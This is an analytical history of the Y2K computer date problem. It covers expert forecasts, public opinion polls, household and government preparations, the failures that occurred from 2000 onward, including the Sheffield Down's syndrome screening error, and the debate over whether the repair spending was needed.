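Ed Yourdon, the software consultant who had doubted that the government would finish its repairs, based his forecast on the record of ordinary programming projects. He told the Los Angeles Times that about 15 per cent of large projects finish late and that programmers usually add about one new error for every thousand lines they write or repair. At that rate, a firm that repaired ten million lines would add ten thousand errors. In March 1999, while others were softening their forecasts, Yourdon said he had grown more pessimistic.

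Yourdon's figures support a forecast of many faults, but he had also predicted social collapse. Late software projects are common and do not normally cause that. Norvig, a computer scientist who himself predicted minor disruption at most, quotes Yourdon as writing in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut" in January 2000 and that the US government would fail. Yourdon added that this was why he had moved from New York to rural New Mexico. Norvig is a critic of Yourdon, but he also records that Yourdon softened this view in October 1999.

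Most programmers were relaxed. The New York Review's essayist spent six months asking software executives and programmers about Y2K and found none with serious concerns. In answer to Yourdon's statistics, they said that companies often delay a product to add features, and little harm follows. Nobody could move the Y2K deadline, so programmers would repair what was urgent and leave the rest. The essay compares book publishers, who often miss their dates, with television news, which goes out on time every evening. The programmers were vouching for their own trade, but they could also point to airline reservation systems, which work 330 days ahead and had been handling dates in 2000 since the spring of 1999.

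Ross Anderson, who taught computer security at Cambridge University, is a useful example of a doubter because he published his odds and then revised them. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports the odds he gave a university seminar in July 1998: a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours; a 15 per cent chance of lesser trouble, such as failures of local utilities; a 60 per cent chance of indirect disruption from business failures overseas; and a 20 per cent chance of no measurable damage to the economy. He said the 5 per cent was only an order of magnitude, and that it made a contingency plan worthwhile.

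In 1998 even this doubter put the chance of some kind of harm at 80 per cent, and he thought his view fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. His forecast depended partly on Yardeni's, so the two were not fully independent evidence. He told the seminar that overseas failures were most likely to affect Cambridge through the end of the stock market boom, which Yardeni had predicted.

By December 1999 Anderson had seen reports from the university's departments and colleges, more than 150 in all, including hospital laboratories, kitchens and an aerial photography unit. Some had repaired or replaced equipment, but he found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university's operations if everyone had ignored it until January.

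The Senate committee's report of February 1999 gave a forecast for each sector of the economy, without odds. A prolonged nationwide blackout was unlikely, but local and regional power cuts were a distinct possibility, especially among about 1,000 small rural electricity companies. Planes would not fall out of the sky, though flights and trade with some countries might suffer. These forecasts were more useful to readers than the 70 per cent figure, though harder to quote.

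### How small faults could become a collapse

Forecasts of collapse depended on the claim that date failures would spread from one system to the next. Yardeni called this the "Domino Effect", and it extended the worry about unready suppliers to every linked system. He thought triage increased the danger because each organisation decided for itself which of its systems were critical, so a supplier might not repair a system that its customers could not do without.

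The arithmetic of linked systems does look alarming. Suppose a factory depends on 100 suppliers and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing for a time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 keep working is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the factory will probably lose at least one supplier.

But losing a supplier leads to a collapse across the whole economy only if each failure causes at least one more on average. Let r be the average number of further failures that each one causes. If r is 0.5, then 100 initial failures cause 50 more, those cause 25, and the total approaches 200. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. Whenever r is below 1, the total is the initial number divided by (1 − r). If r is above 1, the failures keep multiplying until few systems are left to fail.

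Gary North, a Texan who ran one of the best-known Y2K websites, in effect believed that r was above 1 everywhere. According to the New York Review's essay, he thought that leaving even one of the world's computers or power systems unfixed would eventually bring them all down. Yardeni was far less extreme, but he wrote that Y2K would be a non-event "only if the global network is fixed 100%". Taken literally, his claim cannot be right, because computers fail somewhere every day and the global network keeps working.

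Nobody had measured r for Y2K, and the Senate committee conceded that the links between systems made the severity of disruption hard to predict. Ordinary experience suggested that r was low, since firms hold stock, buy from someone else, or go back to paper for a week. Anderson gave a good example from London, where an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate in the early 1990s destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon. Anderson found no report of a firm that went out of business, although companies selling disaster recovery services had long claimed that the average firm could not survive such a loss.

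A pessimist could reply that the bomb struck one district while the rest of the country went on selling computers and sending technicians, whereas Y2K would strike everywhere on the same day and every firm would want the same help. The objection is fair because r does rise when many failures coincide. Its strength therefore depended on how many systems would fail at once, and test results were steadily lowering that estimate. Giga Information Group, a consultancy that had warned about embedded chips, withdrew its warning in January 1999 after finding that only about 3 per cent had even minor problems.

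Some feared failures were specific enough to examine step by step. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA intelligence officer, described one to the Senate committee. A date fault would cut the power in part of the former Soviet Union, and a nuclear reactor there would start to shut down. Its core would need cooling for several more days, and the pumps would need electricity. If the plant's diesel generators ran out of fuel, the core could melt. Each step was possible, though the whole sequence was unlikely. Because Gershwin spelled out the steps, anyone who took the danger seriously could see that delivering more diesel would help prevent a meltdown.

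### How the warning grew as it spread

Technical experts sometimes rate a hazard as minor while the public finds it frightening. In 1988 a group of risk researchers proposed an explanation called the social amplification of risk. They treated news of a hazard as a signal that passes through scientists, reporters, officials, interest groups and friends, who each strengthen some parts of it and weaken others. People then respond to what they have heard, for example by selling shares or demanding new laws, and these responses have effects of their own that can spread well beyond the original hazard. People can also weaken the signal so much that a serious danger is neglected.

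The consultancy Gartner Group estimated the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs at up to $600 billion and became the most visible firm in the field. The bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter put the cost at about a seventh of that and, according to the New York Review's essay, got almost no attention. Reporters had not invented either figure, but readers mostly saw the larger one. Chang also describes entrepreneurs who sold books, "survival kits" and tracts of remote land to people worried about the date.

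Economists worried as much about how people would react as about the computers. Yardeni thought the recession might start in 1999 if consumers became frightened or if bankers refused to lend to firms that seemed unready. By July 1999, analysts at Merrill Lynch thought the only significant financial risk left was panic by consumers or investors.

Large organisations also added to the alarm. Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, argues that the spending was largely wasted, and that the nature of the problem led governments and big institutions to overreact despite their procedures for preventing wasteful investment. His claim about institutions does not depend on his claim about waste, which needs separate evidence. Managers rarely lose their jobs for spending too much on repairs, but they might if their systems fail after years of public warnings.

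Donald MacGregor, a risk researcher, applied the framework to Y2K in a book chapter, *Public response to Y2K* (2003). The National Science Foundation (1999) had funded a series of surveys during 1999, and its summary of the project attributes public unease to uncertainty among experts, who mostly expected minor problems or none but could not be certain there would be none. People who also heard the press reports could only conclude that nobody fully understood the problem. Experts can therefore raise concern by honestly saying that a problem is unlikely.

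In the last round of these surveys, the Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *Y2K Perceptions Survey* (1999) asked people how concerned they were about Y2K, and also whether they worried more about it or about car accidents, bacteria in food, local crime and eleven other things. The second question is worth copying, because someone can be concerned about Y2K and still worry more about bacteria in food.

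The framework is better at describing an episode afterwards than at predicting one, because it allows a signal to grow or shrink and so is compatible with almost any outcome. MacGregor's subtitle adds "risk adaptation" to "social amplification", and the polls show why he might want both terms.

### Preachers and survivalists

People were predicting the end of the world on specific dates long before computers. MIT Libraries' *Year 139* (2011) introduces *Time Bomb 2000*, by Yourdon and Jennifer Yourdon, with a list of earlier failed predictions. One was a flood that London astronomers expected on 1 February 1524. Some American Christians connected the computer fault with prophecy, although they disagreed about what it meant.

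Jerry Falwell, the Baptist preacher who had founded the political movement Moral Majority, told his congregation in 1998 that God might use Y2K to humble the nation and bring about a religious revival. He also sold a video on how Christians should prepare. Like many American evangelicals, Falwell believed that Christ would take believers up to heaven before a time of great suffering on Earth, so signs of disorder fitted what he already expected. Gary North, by contrast, belonged to Christian Reconstruction, a small movement that expects Christians to rebuild society under biblical law before Christ returns. A collapse of banks and governments would have removed the institutions he wanted to replace, which gave him a reason to find collapse plausible but does not show that he was insincere.

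Some people outside the churches also felt both fear and hope. Some activists on the left thought the breakdown of complicated systems might teach people to depend on their neighbours again, and parts of the militia movement on the right expected it to prove them correct about the federal government.

It is much harder to say how many people shared such views. Sermons and websites show only what leaders taught, and many listeners may have done nothing. In *Y2K*, a set of notes on how officials should talk to the public, Sandman wrote that millions of people took end-of-the-world thinking seriously, "at least unconsciously", and transferred those fears to computer chips. A claim about unconscious belief is nearly impossible to test. MacGregor's surveyors asked people more directly whether they saw Y2K as God's punishment for moral corruption, and whether they had heard of, or attended, church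 meetings on the subject.

People could prepare for disaster without being religious or thinking disaster likely. Anderson, the doubter, bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well in 1996, partly because of the possibility of chaos in 2000. For someone who would like a country house anyway, buying one is a low-cost precaution if the risk is around 5 per cent.

### What Americans told Gallup

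*Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer* (Gallup, 1998) reports the first Gallup poll to ask about Y2K, conducted by telephone with 1,003 adults in June 1998. Gallup repeated many of the questions until the end of 1999, with samples of about the same size in most rounds and a margin of error of three points. The table gives percentages.

| Answer | Jun 1998 | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
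|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard "a great deal" about the problem | – | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Expects major problems | 48 | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Expects major problems personally | 20 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | – | 56 | – | 36 | – | 29 |
| Will stockpile food and water (from a list) | – | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| Will stock up on food (own words) | – | – | 22 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
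| Will withdraw a large amount of cash (from a list) | – | 31 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Will buy a generator or wood stove (from a list) | – | 17 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

In June 1998 Gallup asked whether computer mistakes would cause "major problems or only minor problems", and recorded "no problems" only if people volunteered it. From December it offered "no problems at all" as a third choice, so the June figures are not quite comparable with the rest. The new wording probably explains little of the fall from 48 to 34 per cent in the share expecting major problems, since people who expected no problems would have been more likely to choose "minor" than "major" in June.

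Fear fell as attention rose, contrary to the simplest version of amplification, in which more coverage produces more alarm. In 1998 many people had heard only that computers everywhere might fail. By the spring of 1999 the news included test results and completion rates, and some of the best-known pessimists were changing their minds. Peter de Jager wrote in "Doomsday Avoided" that "we've finally broken the back of the Y2K problem". Some of this good news was public relations. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's technology department declared 75 per cent of its critical systems repaired, and that three days later the state's auditor found two-thirds of the systems not ready. Even so, most of the change in opinion was in the direction the evidence justified.

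People consistently worried less about themselves than about others. In June 1998, 48 per cent expected major problems, but only 20 per cent expected them in their own lives. On 28 December 1999, Gallup found that 70 per cent still thought major problems were likely in other countries. That belief was reasonable, because the Senate committee had been telling them so for a year.

Plans to stockpile rose while fear fell, probably partly because of official advice. On 24 February 1999 the Senate committee compared Y2K to a winter storm and suggested preparing for it the same way. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) adopted the same comparison, and the American Red Cross recommended supplies for several days to a week, when some doomsayers were recommending six to eight weeks. A family that bought extra water because the Red Cross suggested it was showing trust in officials. Gallup's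 stockpiling figure rose most, from 26 to 39 per cent, between December 1998 and the first week of March 1999, though the timing doesn't prove that the advice caused the rise.

### What households did

Oregon State University researchers found that 42 per cent of Oregonians had made some preparations, 36 per cent planned none, and 2 per cent expected major problems in the country. In the Chicago poll of December 1999, people were preparing for what their neighbours might do. Of the 515 respondents, 40 per cent wanted to store water, 36 per cent extra cash and 34 per cent food.

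YouGov's later poll on people's memories gives a rough check on the plans reported to Gallup. Nine per cent of Americans aged 30 or over recalled that their family had withdrawn cash, the same share that had mentioned keeping more cash on hand when Gallup asked an open-ended question about plans. Only 7 per cent recalled stockpiling, whereas 20 per cent had told Gallup they would stock up on food. Some people presumably never did, others will have forgotten buying a few extra tins, and the youngest people in the YouGov sample were children in 1999.

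The Federal Reserve prepared for larger withdrawals, estimating that the average household would take out $500, or $50 billion across roughly 100 million American households. Chang gives the same figure for the extra currency the Fed planned to print in case Americans rushed to the banks. Bank customers seemed less worried. In a poll on BankersOnline, 82 per cent said they would keep to their usual banking routine, though 86 per cent expected to confirm their balances before the end of the year. A printed record of a balance is a sensible precaution against computer error and costs the bank almost nothing.

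The gap between listed and spontaneous answers was clearest for generators. In December 1999, 12 per cent said they would buy a generator or wood stove when Gallup read out the item, but only 4 per cent mentioned a generator or heater unprompted. It is harder to tell how many people bought guns. Gallup noted reports in 1998 that some alarmed citizens were arming themselves, but its list of eight precautions did not include guns. MacGregor's surveyors asked only about attitudes, namely whether being ready for social unrest outweighed the safety risks of owning a gun.

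### Plans for an emergency

Governments prepared for outcomes they told the public not to expect. Canada's armed forces kept troops on standby for the rollover under a plan called Operation Abacus. The US State Department said in March 1999 that it was considering travel warnings and evacuation plans for Americans in countries that might have serious trouble. Barnett, who worked on an American military planning project about Y2K abroad, described possible responses ranging from a small team sent to repair one network to a full humanitarian mission. The project took no position on how likely any of this was.

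Contingency planning in the United States started late. In February 1999 the Senate committee found that FEMA's contingency plans were still drafts and that there was no national plan to keep essential services running. Officials put more effort into reassuring the public. FEMA's deputy director said there was no need to hoard, empty bank accounts or "head for the hills". John Koskinen promised to fly from Washington to New York on New Year's Eve and back the next morning.

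In Britain the two messages conflicted. Anderson complained that governments were telling citizens not to panic while making "panicky contingency plans in private". When Action 2000, the British agency for the problem, tried to advise people to store a few weeks' supplies, government press officers quickly contradicted it. Anderson's criticism of the muddle is fair, but governments can consistently plan for an event they think unlikely. A 5 per cent chance of a long power cut is reason enough to plan for one. But the public sees the troops without knowing how low the odds are. Governments could have reduced the confusion by publishing rough odds alongside the plans, though the committee thought the data for such odds did not exist.

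Cambridge's plan was cheaper than most. Anderson told his colleagues that if Britain was in chaos in January, the university could send its students home and teach the missed term in the summer, as it had done during outbreaks of plague.

### Whether it was a panic

Even the few who moved to the country, like Yourdon, did so up to two years ahead, after making arrangements, which is not flight in the sociologists' sense. Some people did panic in the everyday sense of feeling extreme fear, but they were a minority. In December 1998, 4 per cent of Gallup's respondents expected a total economic breakdown. If the sample was representative, that was around eight million adults, many more than the "handful" of survivalists the Senate committee thought the press was exaggerating. A year later, 1 per cent expected this. The share planning to withdraw all their money from the bank fell from 16 to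 6 per cent over the same period, and Gallup had suggested the idea to respondents by including it in a list.

A survey of a southern American state two months before the date found almost the opposite of what the headlines suggested. *Rejection of crisis information* describes the public there as "relatively apathetic" and reports that people saw no personal risk. "Apathetic" may be too strong, since people who buy a week's water are not indifferent. But pessimists also complained that people were not taking the danger seriously. Yourdon (1998), in *Year 2000*, wrote that most citizens and small business owners "blithely ignore" the possibility of disruption, and Umpleby observed that managers who learned of the danger often went through a period of denial before they acted. The general public could fairly be called worried in 1998, but by December 1999 most people were only being careful.

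## What failed on 1 January 2000 and after

The new year began in New Zealand at six in the morning of 31 December, Washington time, so American officials had eighteen hours to see what it did to other countries' computers. According to *Y2K Redux* (Neumann, 2020), a computer scientist's list of date faults, Indonesia also planned to see what happened in New Zealand and then make quick repairs. Jakarta would have had six hours to do this before its own midnight.

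John Koskinen's council monitored the date change in the United States from an Information Coordination Center with a staff of 175 to 200. According to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which sent people to work there, federal agencies and industry groups reported only incidents that might affect normal service. Each sector of the economy started at green, and a serious enough incident would have changed it to yellow or red. Koskinen briefed the press regularly as midnight moved west. For the first time, emergency managers in all fifty states were on duty at once for the same hazard. The International Y2K Cooperation Center gathered reports from other governments, and 142 countries had sent them by 4 January, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

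Officials monitoring for Y2K failures had little to deal with. On 1 January the Department of Defense (2000) told reporters about a cash register in Okinawa that would not process receipts, but also admitted one significant failure. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that Koskinen's office would monitor around the clock until Tuesday morning, then probably switch to a daily routine. The Pentagon closed its own operations centre that Tuesday. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), deputy defence secretary John Hamre said this was because the centre had not had enough significant work.

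Things still went wrong, for four reasons. Some organisations had left faults unrepaired, and others had made repairs that failed. Some faults were set to occur on other dates. Others produced wrong results that looked normal, so nobody recognised them for months.

### Faults left unrepaired

A customer of a video shop in New York State received a bill for $91,250 for *The General's Daughter*. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a computer scientist who had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, describes this as the cost of renting the film for 100 years. The program had evidently read one of its two dates as 1900 and charged $2.50 a day for 36,500 days, ignoring leap days. The bill was obviously wrong, so it probably did no harm.

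The payroll program at Berlin's German Opera treated the year 2000 as 1900 and calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95, presumably because it dropped the minus sign from −95. Affected employees lost a government subsidy for families with children.

In Pyeongchon, near Seoul, about 900 families lost their heating in midwinter. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) attributes a loss of heat and hot water in a Korean apartment building to the date fault but does not identify the part that failed. The most likely cause is a failed controller, which can leave a working boiler switched off. In June 1998 the building company Bovis had warned the owners of 870 of its buildings that heating and ventilation might fail, because such systems use dates to decide when to switch machinery on and off. The Center reported in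 early February that all the services on its list were running again.

Some owners left faults unrepaired because they believed their equipment had none. A hospital in Sri Lanka had a supplier's certificate that its portable heart monitor was compliant. At the rollover the monitor's date changed to 1994, and when staff set it to 2000 it changed to 2094. The hospital had no other monitor of this kind and could no longer use the part that analysed the recordings. The fault resembles one that Thomas found in the start-up software of some personal computers from 1994 and 1995, which reset any date after 1999 to 1994.

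Small American shops had less excuse, because they had not installed a free upgrade that the supplier of their card-payment software offered in 1999. Without it, the software could charge customers twice for the same purchase. Card companies already found 2,000 to 3,000 duplicates among 100 million transactions a day, so they had a way of catching the extra ones.

A fault in certain kidney dialysis machines was potentially much more dangerous. If a machine had the wrong date, its automatic disinfecting cycle might not run, and one patient could infect the next. The Center issued a worldwide alert on 3 January and later said it had no reports of injuries. Britain's representative told the other national coordinators on 4 January that the problem did not appear to be a Y2K fault.

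### Repairs that failed

A repair caused the American failure that the Pentagon took most seriously. A ground station that turns signals from spy satellites into usable images stopped processing them shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time (7 p.m. in Washington), though the satellites stayed under control. Pentagon officials had spent New Year's Eve assuring the press that the bug had not affected any defence system, according to CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky*.

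Computer staff had installed a patch, a small piece of corrective code, to protect the station from the date change. Hamre, quoted in Inside Defense, said testing had missed the flaw because the station ran all the time and had no spare system to test on, so staff tested the repairs in segments. He said each segment worked on its own, but the segments failed to work together.

Accounts of the damage differ. The Chicago Tribune described the photographic satellites as all but blind for nearly three days, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the outage had lasted only a few hours before a backup took over, and at the Department of Defense's briefing on 13 January he said, "The story was wrong." But Murray (2000), in *Defense*, also wrote of a three-day outage. Thomas's account reconciles most of this. The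 station processed nothing for two and a half hours, and the emergency fix then left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. The Pentagon could call that a working system, but analysts waiting for pictures might have disagreed. Hamre said the event had "insignificant consequences". Outsiders can't check this, because the Pentagon would not discuss some aspects of the failure. The timing was bad, since American intelligence agencies were on alert that weekend for terrorists who might exploit computer failures.

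Ed Yourdon had warned that programmers would add errors while removing others, and this happened in many civilian systems. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K repairs put wrong data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers got correct bills a month late. Ameritech updated the software behind Milwaukee's telephone directory and introduced so many errors into the government listings that it had to reprint those listings. In Hong Kong, a computer network dated a new file 2028 instead of 2000. A program had apparently added 28 years to the date, as the 28-year shift requires, but nothing had first subtracted them.

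Replacing a system could also go wrong. Thomas describes an Australian utility whose hastily introduced new system left it unable to collect direct debits, send accurate bills or monitor its own finances. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. The Senate committee's list omits the case because no program had misread a date, though the failure probably did more damage than most of those listed.

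### Faults on other dates

On 28 December 1999, card machines in British shops rejected valid cards. Racal had made the machines and HSBC had supplied them, and Neumann's list puts the number at 20,000. The software looked four working days ahead when it processed a payment. If it counted public holidays as working days, it reached Monday 3 January 2000, a date the machines could not handle. Thousands of shops and their customers suffered delays, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales by the next day.

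The leap day was the next worry. In *Y2K: Looking Ahead, Looking Back*, an American military article from early 2000, an official reported that 18 months of testing had exposed almost as many leap-year faults as rollover faults. The official expected a quiet day because staff had been repairing both kinds. Neumann records a leap-day failure in the Berlin fire department's dispatching system, which had also had trouble in January. Reports first blamed faulty network cards and later a Y2K repair that mishandled leading zeros, as in "01" for January.

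Software could also fail on the last day of a leap year. On 31 December 1996, an aluminium smelter's control software subtracted the number of the day from 366, got zero instead of the positive number it required, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about the fault in time and took over by hand. Norwegian trains stopped on 31 December 2000. Neumann's one-line entry gives no cause, but software that did not allow for a 366th day would explain the date. He also lists 7-Eleven shops that could not process credit cards from 1 January 2001, and says the Y2K repair to his own email program, a short-sighted temporary fix, failed that day.

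Other repairs lasted until the end of 2019. On 1 January 2020, programs that used windowing with a cut-off at 20 began to read the current year as 1920. The Senate committee had warned in its final report of trouble as the "pivot year" approached, and Thomas said in 2017 that nobody knew how many such systems were left.

In January 2020 Neumann began a new part of his list with "Y2K Strikes Again!" Thomas had pointed him to a faulty product that might have had an expired window. Its makers wrote it after 2000 but may have used a library of ready-made code from before then. If so, a customer who bought new software in 2010 could have acquired a repair from 1998 without knowing it. This explanation was only a suspicion. No international centre was collecting reports by then, so the number of programs that failed is unknown.

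Other windows for interpreting two-digit years have yet to expire. Version 8.0 of the programming language Tcl reads 00 to 38 as 2000 to 2038, and the start-up software of some personal computers reads 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079. The Senate committee also noted that most repairs outside the United States consisted of setting clocks back, a temporary fix that owners would eventually have to replace with a permanent one.

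### The Sheffield screening program

The most serious harm in these accounts came from a laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, which screened pregnant women for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Chozos (2009), in *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service*, reconstructs what happened from the official inquiry's report.

The laboratory's program, which dated from 1988, started from the known risk for the mother's age and adjusted it for substances in her blood. If the result was above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, doctors offered a test of the fluid around the foetus. They did not offer the test to everyone because it causes a miscarriage in about one case in 200. From 4 January 2000 the program got the mothers' ages wrong. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* reports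 that the hospital told one patient, Jane Green, in February that her risk was 1 in 1,320, and later corrected it to 1 in 80. If her blood results were the same in both calculations, the wrong age made her risk look more than 16 times smaller and put it well below the cut-off instead of well above it.

Neither figure would look odd on a form. The fault showed only when many women's results were seen together, and people at other hospitals noticed it first. In mid-January a liaison sister at one of them noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back and telephoned the laboratory. Soon afterwards the laboratory classed an older woman as low risk, although the service treated everyone over 35 as high risk, and the sister rang again. The scientist who took up her report asked a colleague who had tested the program for Y2K, and the colleague said everything was fine. The scientist did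 not enter the report in the book the laboratory kept by the telephone for abnormal results.

From late April a midwife coordinator at a third hospital made the same complaint. One of her calls reached the same scientist, who did not connect it with the calls in January. An audit of the results had been requested in April but not yet carried out. When the head of department found the audit results on his desk on 18 May, he did not realise what they were. By then the coordinator had decided to put her concerns in writing.

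On 17 May antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct unrelated errors in two women's dates of birth, one of which was wrong by a couple of years. The decisive clue came when the scientist typed in the new dates and saw that the risks did not change. A week later the laboratory reached one of the program's writers, who found the fault and removed it within 37 minutes.

Chozos reports that 158 women had wrongly low results. The first press report, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, gave 154, and the paper's later article on the inquiry, *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, gave 150, out of some 4,000 tested by nine hospitals. The sources disagree more seriously about the outcomes. Chozos reports that two of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, while The Independent reported four births and two abortions.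 Chozos's figures are more likely to be right because he worked from the inquiry's report and they match Neumann's entry, which mentions four unnoticed cases.

Thomas can't be right that the error came to light when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, because the women were still pregnant, at between 18 and 35 weeks, when they learned of the mistake.

According to The Independent, the inquiry concluded that years of success had made staff overconfident in the software. When the results looked odd, they "just thought it was a different mixture of women". The Y2K test seems to have made this worse by giving the laboratory a reason to dismiss the sister's warning.

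### Why the count is incomplete

The official lists of failures could not include the one in Sheffield. The Senate committee published its final report and disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. That was too early for their lists to cover faults that occurred on the leap day or at the end of the year, or any that took months to find.

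The lists also omit much of what happened in January. The Senate committee counted 32 countries that had listed no incidents with the Center despite news reports of some. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, attributed this to embarrassment and told the Senate that some people had later denied problems the committee had examples of, Deseret News reported. Firms had no more reason to disclose their failures, and could correct a wrong invoice without telling anyone else.

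Surveys suggest that many failures went unreported. Britain was one of the 32 countries, yet the committee cites surveys in which about 5 per cent of British private firms had computer failures. In France more than 15 per cent of small businesses had malfunctions. Where there are hundreds of thousands of firms, even 5 per cent means many thousands of incidents, nearly all of them too small for a national coordinator to hear about.

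Countries also had different reporting rules. Japan required institutions in even its remotest regions to report every possible Y2K glitch. Bruce McConnell, the Center's director, thought that most other governments had probably asked only for serious ones. The Center's summary lists 47 glitches for Japan and 87 for Sweden, which had about a fourteenth of Japan's population. Swedish computers were surely not that much worse, so the figures depend on how hard each country looked and what it counted as a glitch.

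Some entries do not belong on the lists. The Senate committee said it could not verify each incident or attribute it to Y2K with certainty, and its list includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, with no cause given. It also has separate headings for "Republic of Korea" and "South Korea", and the apartment building without heat appears under both. The Center listed late water bills in Harare, but its own entry gives the cause as clerks' lack of training on a new system.

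Later accounts can exaggerate too. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the reports from early 2000 describe milder problems. In Spain, one plant had a calculation error that staff solved immediately, and another had trouble with access to restricted areas for two hours. In its section on American utilities, the Senate committee lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants. It also lists a fault in Ukraine that cut power generation by 45 per cent. Fifteen may be a fair count of reactors with a date fault, but these reports do not support 15 shutdowns.

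## Was the year 2000 repair work needed?

Most of the faults that got past the repairs were small. The people who ran the repair programmes credit the repairs for this. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. Few failures in a country that had made extensive repairs would fit both views, and much of the debate is therefore about places that had repaired little.

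### What the cost figures include

The Senate committee put American spending at $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. The $100 billion figure came from the Commerce Department, which had reviewed the available reports of actual spending in autumn 1999. John Koskinen thought this was close to half of world spending, so he doubled it to $200 billion, as he explained the following January in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000).

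The research firm IDC gave higher figures. According to Computerworld's *Y2K: The good, the bad and the crazy*, IDC calculated in 2006 that American organisations spent $134 billion on preparation and New Year's Eve, and another $13 billion fixing minor problems in 2000 and 2001. Its worldwide figure for work before the rollover was $308 billion. An earlier IDC report, which Tech Monitor summarised, gave $297 billion for 1995 to 2001, or 2.9 per cent of all computing budgets in those years. Australia's official estimate was about A$12 billion for the whole economy. Quiggin suspected this was too high, because the national government, which had prepared more systematically than most, put the cost of its own programme at only A$544 million.

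These totals include much more than date repairs. Koskinen said a significant part of the money bought new equipment, and many companies replaced old systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway. If a firm bought a $10 million system in 1999 instead of 2001, the whole $10 million could count as Y2K spending, though the date problem had only brought the purchase forward by two years. The totals also cover emergency plans and extra staff for the holiday. Organisations had no agreed method of counting, and many assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code.

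Most organisations could afford the repairs. Umpleby reports that they usually cost less than 1 per cent of operating revenue, so managers could spend the money first and adjust their budgets later. One exception was Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 American department stores, which spent $10 million on new tills and other hardware. When it filed for bankruptcy, it blamed slow sales and unexpected Y2K costs.

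### The case that the work averted disaster

Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work in early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". He meant that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have had great difficulty calculating what they owed and were owed, payrolls would have failed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time.

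The best evidence that the work was needed comes from tests on unrepaired systems. In 1997 Chrysler shut an assembly plant in Michigan and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. Los Angeles County examined thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 per cent of its "intelligent" ones would have stopped, but Koskinen did not explain what the county counted as a stoppage.

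Other tests found far fewer faults. Thomas cites the food company Kraft, which tested 832 of the small industrial computers that control its machinery. About 10 per cent used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three machines, had a date fault. Kraft still had a reason to check, because it could not sell food without knowing it was properly cooked.

The case for repair is strongest for large financial systems, which were hard to fix quickly. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that it would begin to fail in 1999, when 180-day deposits first ran past the end of the year, and that current accounts would follow at the rollover. The bank went ahead, and later spent a fortune on the repair because it had altered the package so much. A bank with a vast number of accounts cannot write cheques by hand for a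 month, as a small office can. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999, so waiting for such systems to fail could have meant months or years without them.

The argument that companies would not have spent so much for nothing is less convincing. Congressman Stephen Horn made it in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), saying that boards of directors would not have permitted such spending. But many boards can make the same mistake, especially if dissent is unwelcome. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, an anonymous manager recalled telling senior colleagues that they had overspent. He was "promptly called on the carpet" and went back to writing contingency plans.

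### The case for fixing on failure

Quiggin favoured a vigorous repair effort for the few systems that an organisation could not do without, even briefly, and fixing the rest only when they failed, a policy known as fix on failure. He reasoned that software has always had faults and organisations have always coped with them. Where failure would be intolerable, engineers add independent backups or design the equipment to stop in a safe position, as the barriers at a level crossing drop when the power goes off. Programmers also know that date calculations are unreliable. He argued that leap years must have caused wrong dates every four years since the 1960s, yet nobody had thought the results worth reporting.

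He also expected the faults to be spread over time. Payroll and accounting programs handle both past and future dates, and many use financial years that begin before January. If the failures did not all happen on one morning, firms that waited would be less likely to face the long queue for technicians that Koskinen had warned about.

The best evidence for Quiggin's policy comes from Koskinen's own Council. Its final report mentions surveys before the rollover in which over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Some people took this as a sign of how widespread the problem was. The Council believed it also showed that companies could fix most Y2K faults without inconveniencing anyone, which is close to Quiggin's point.

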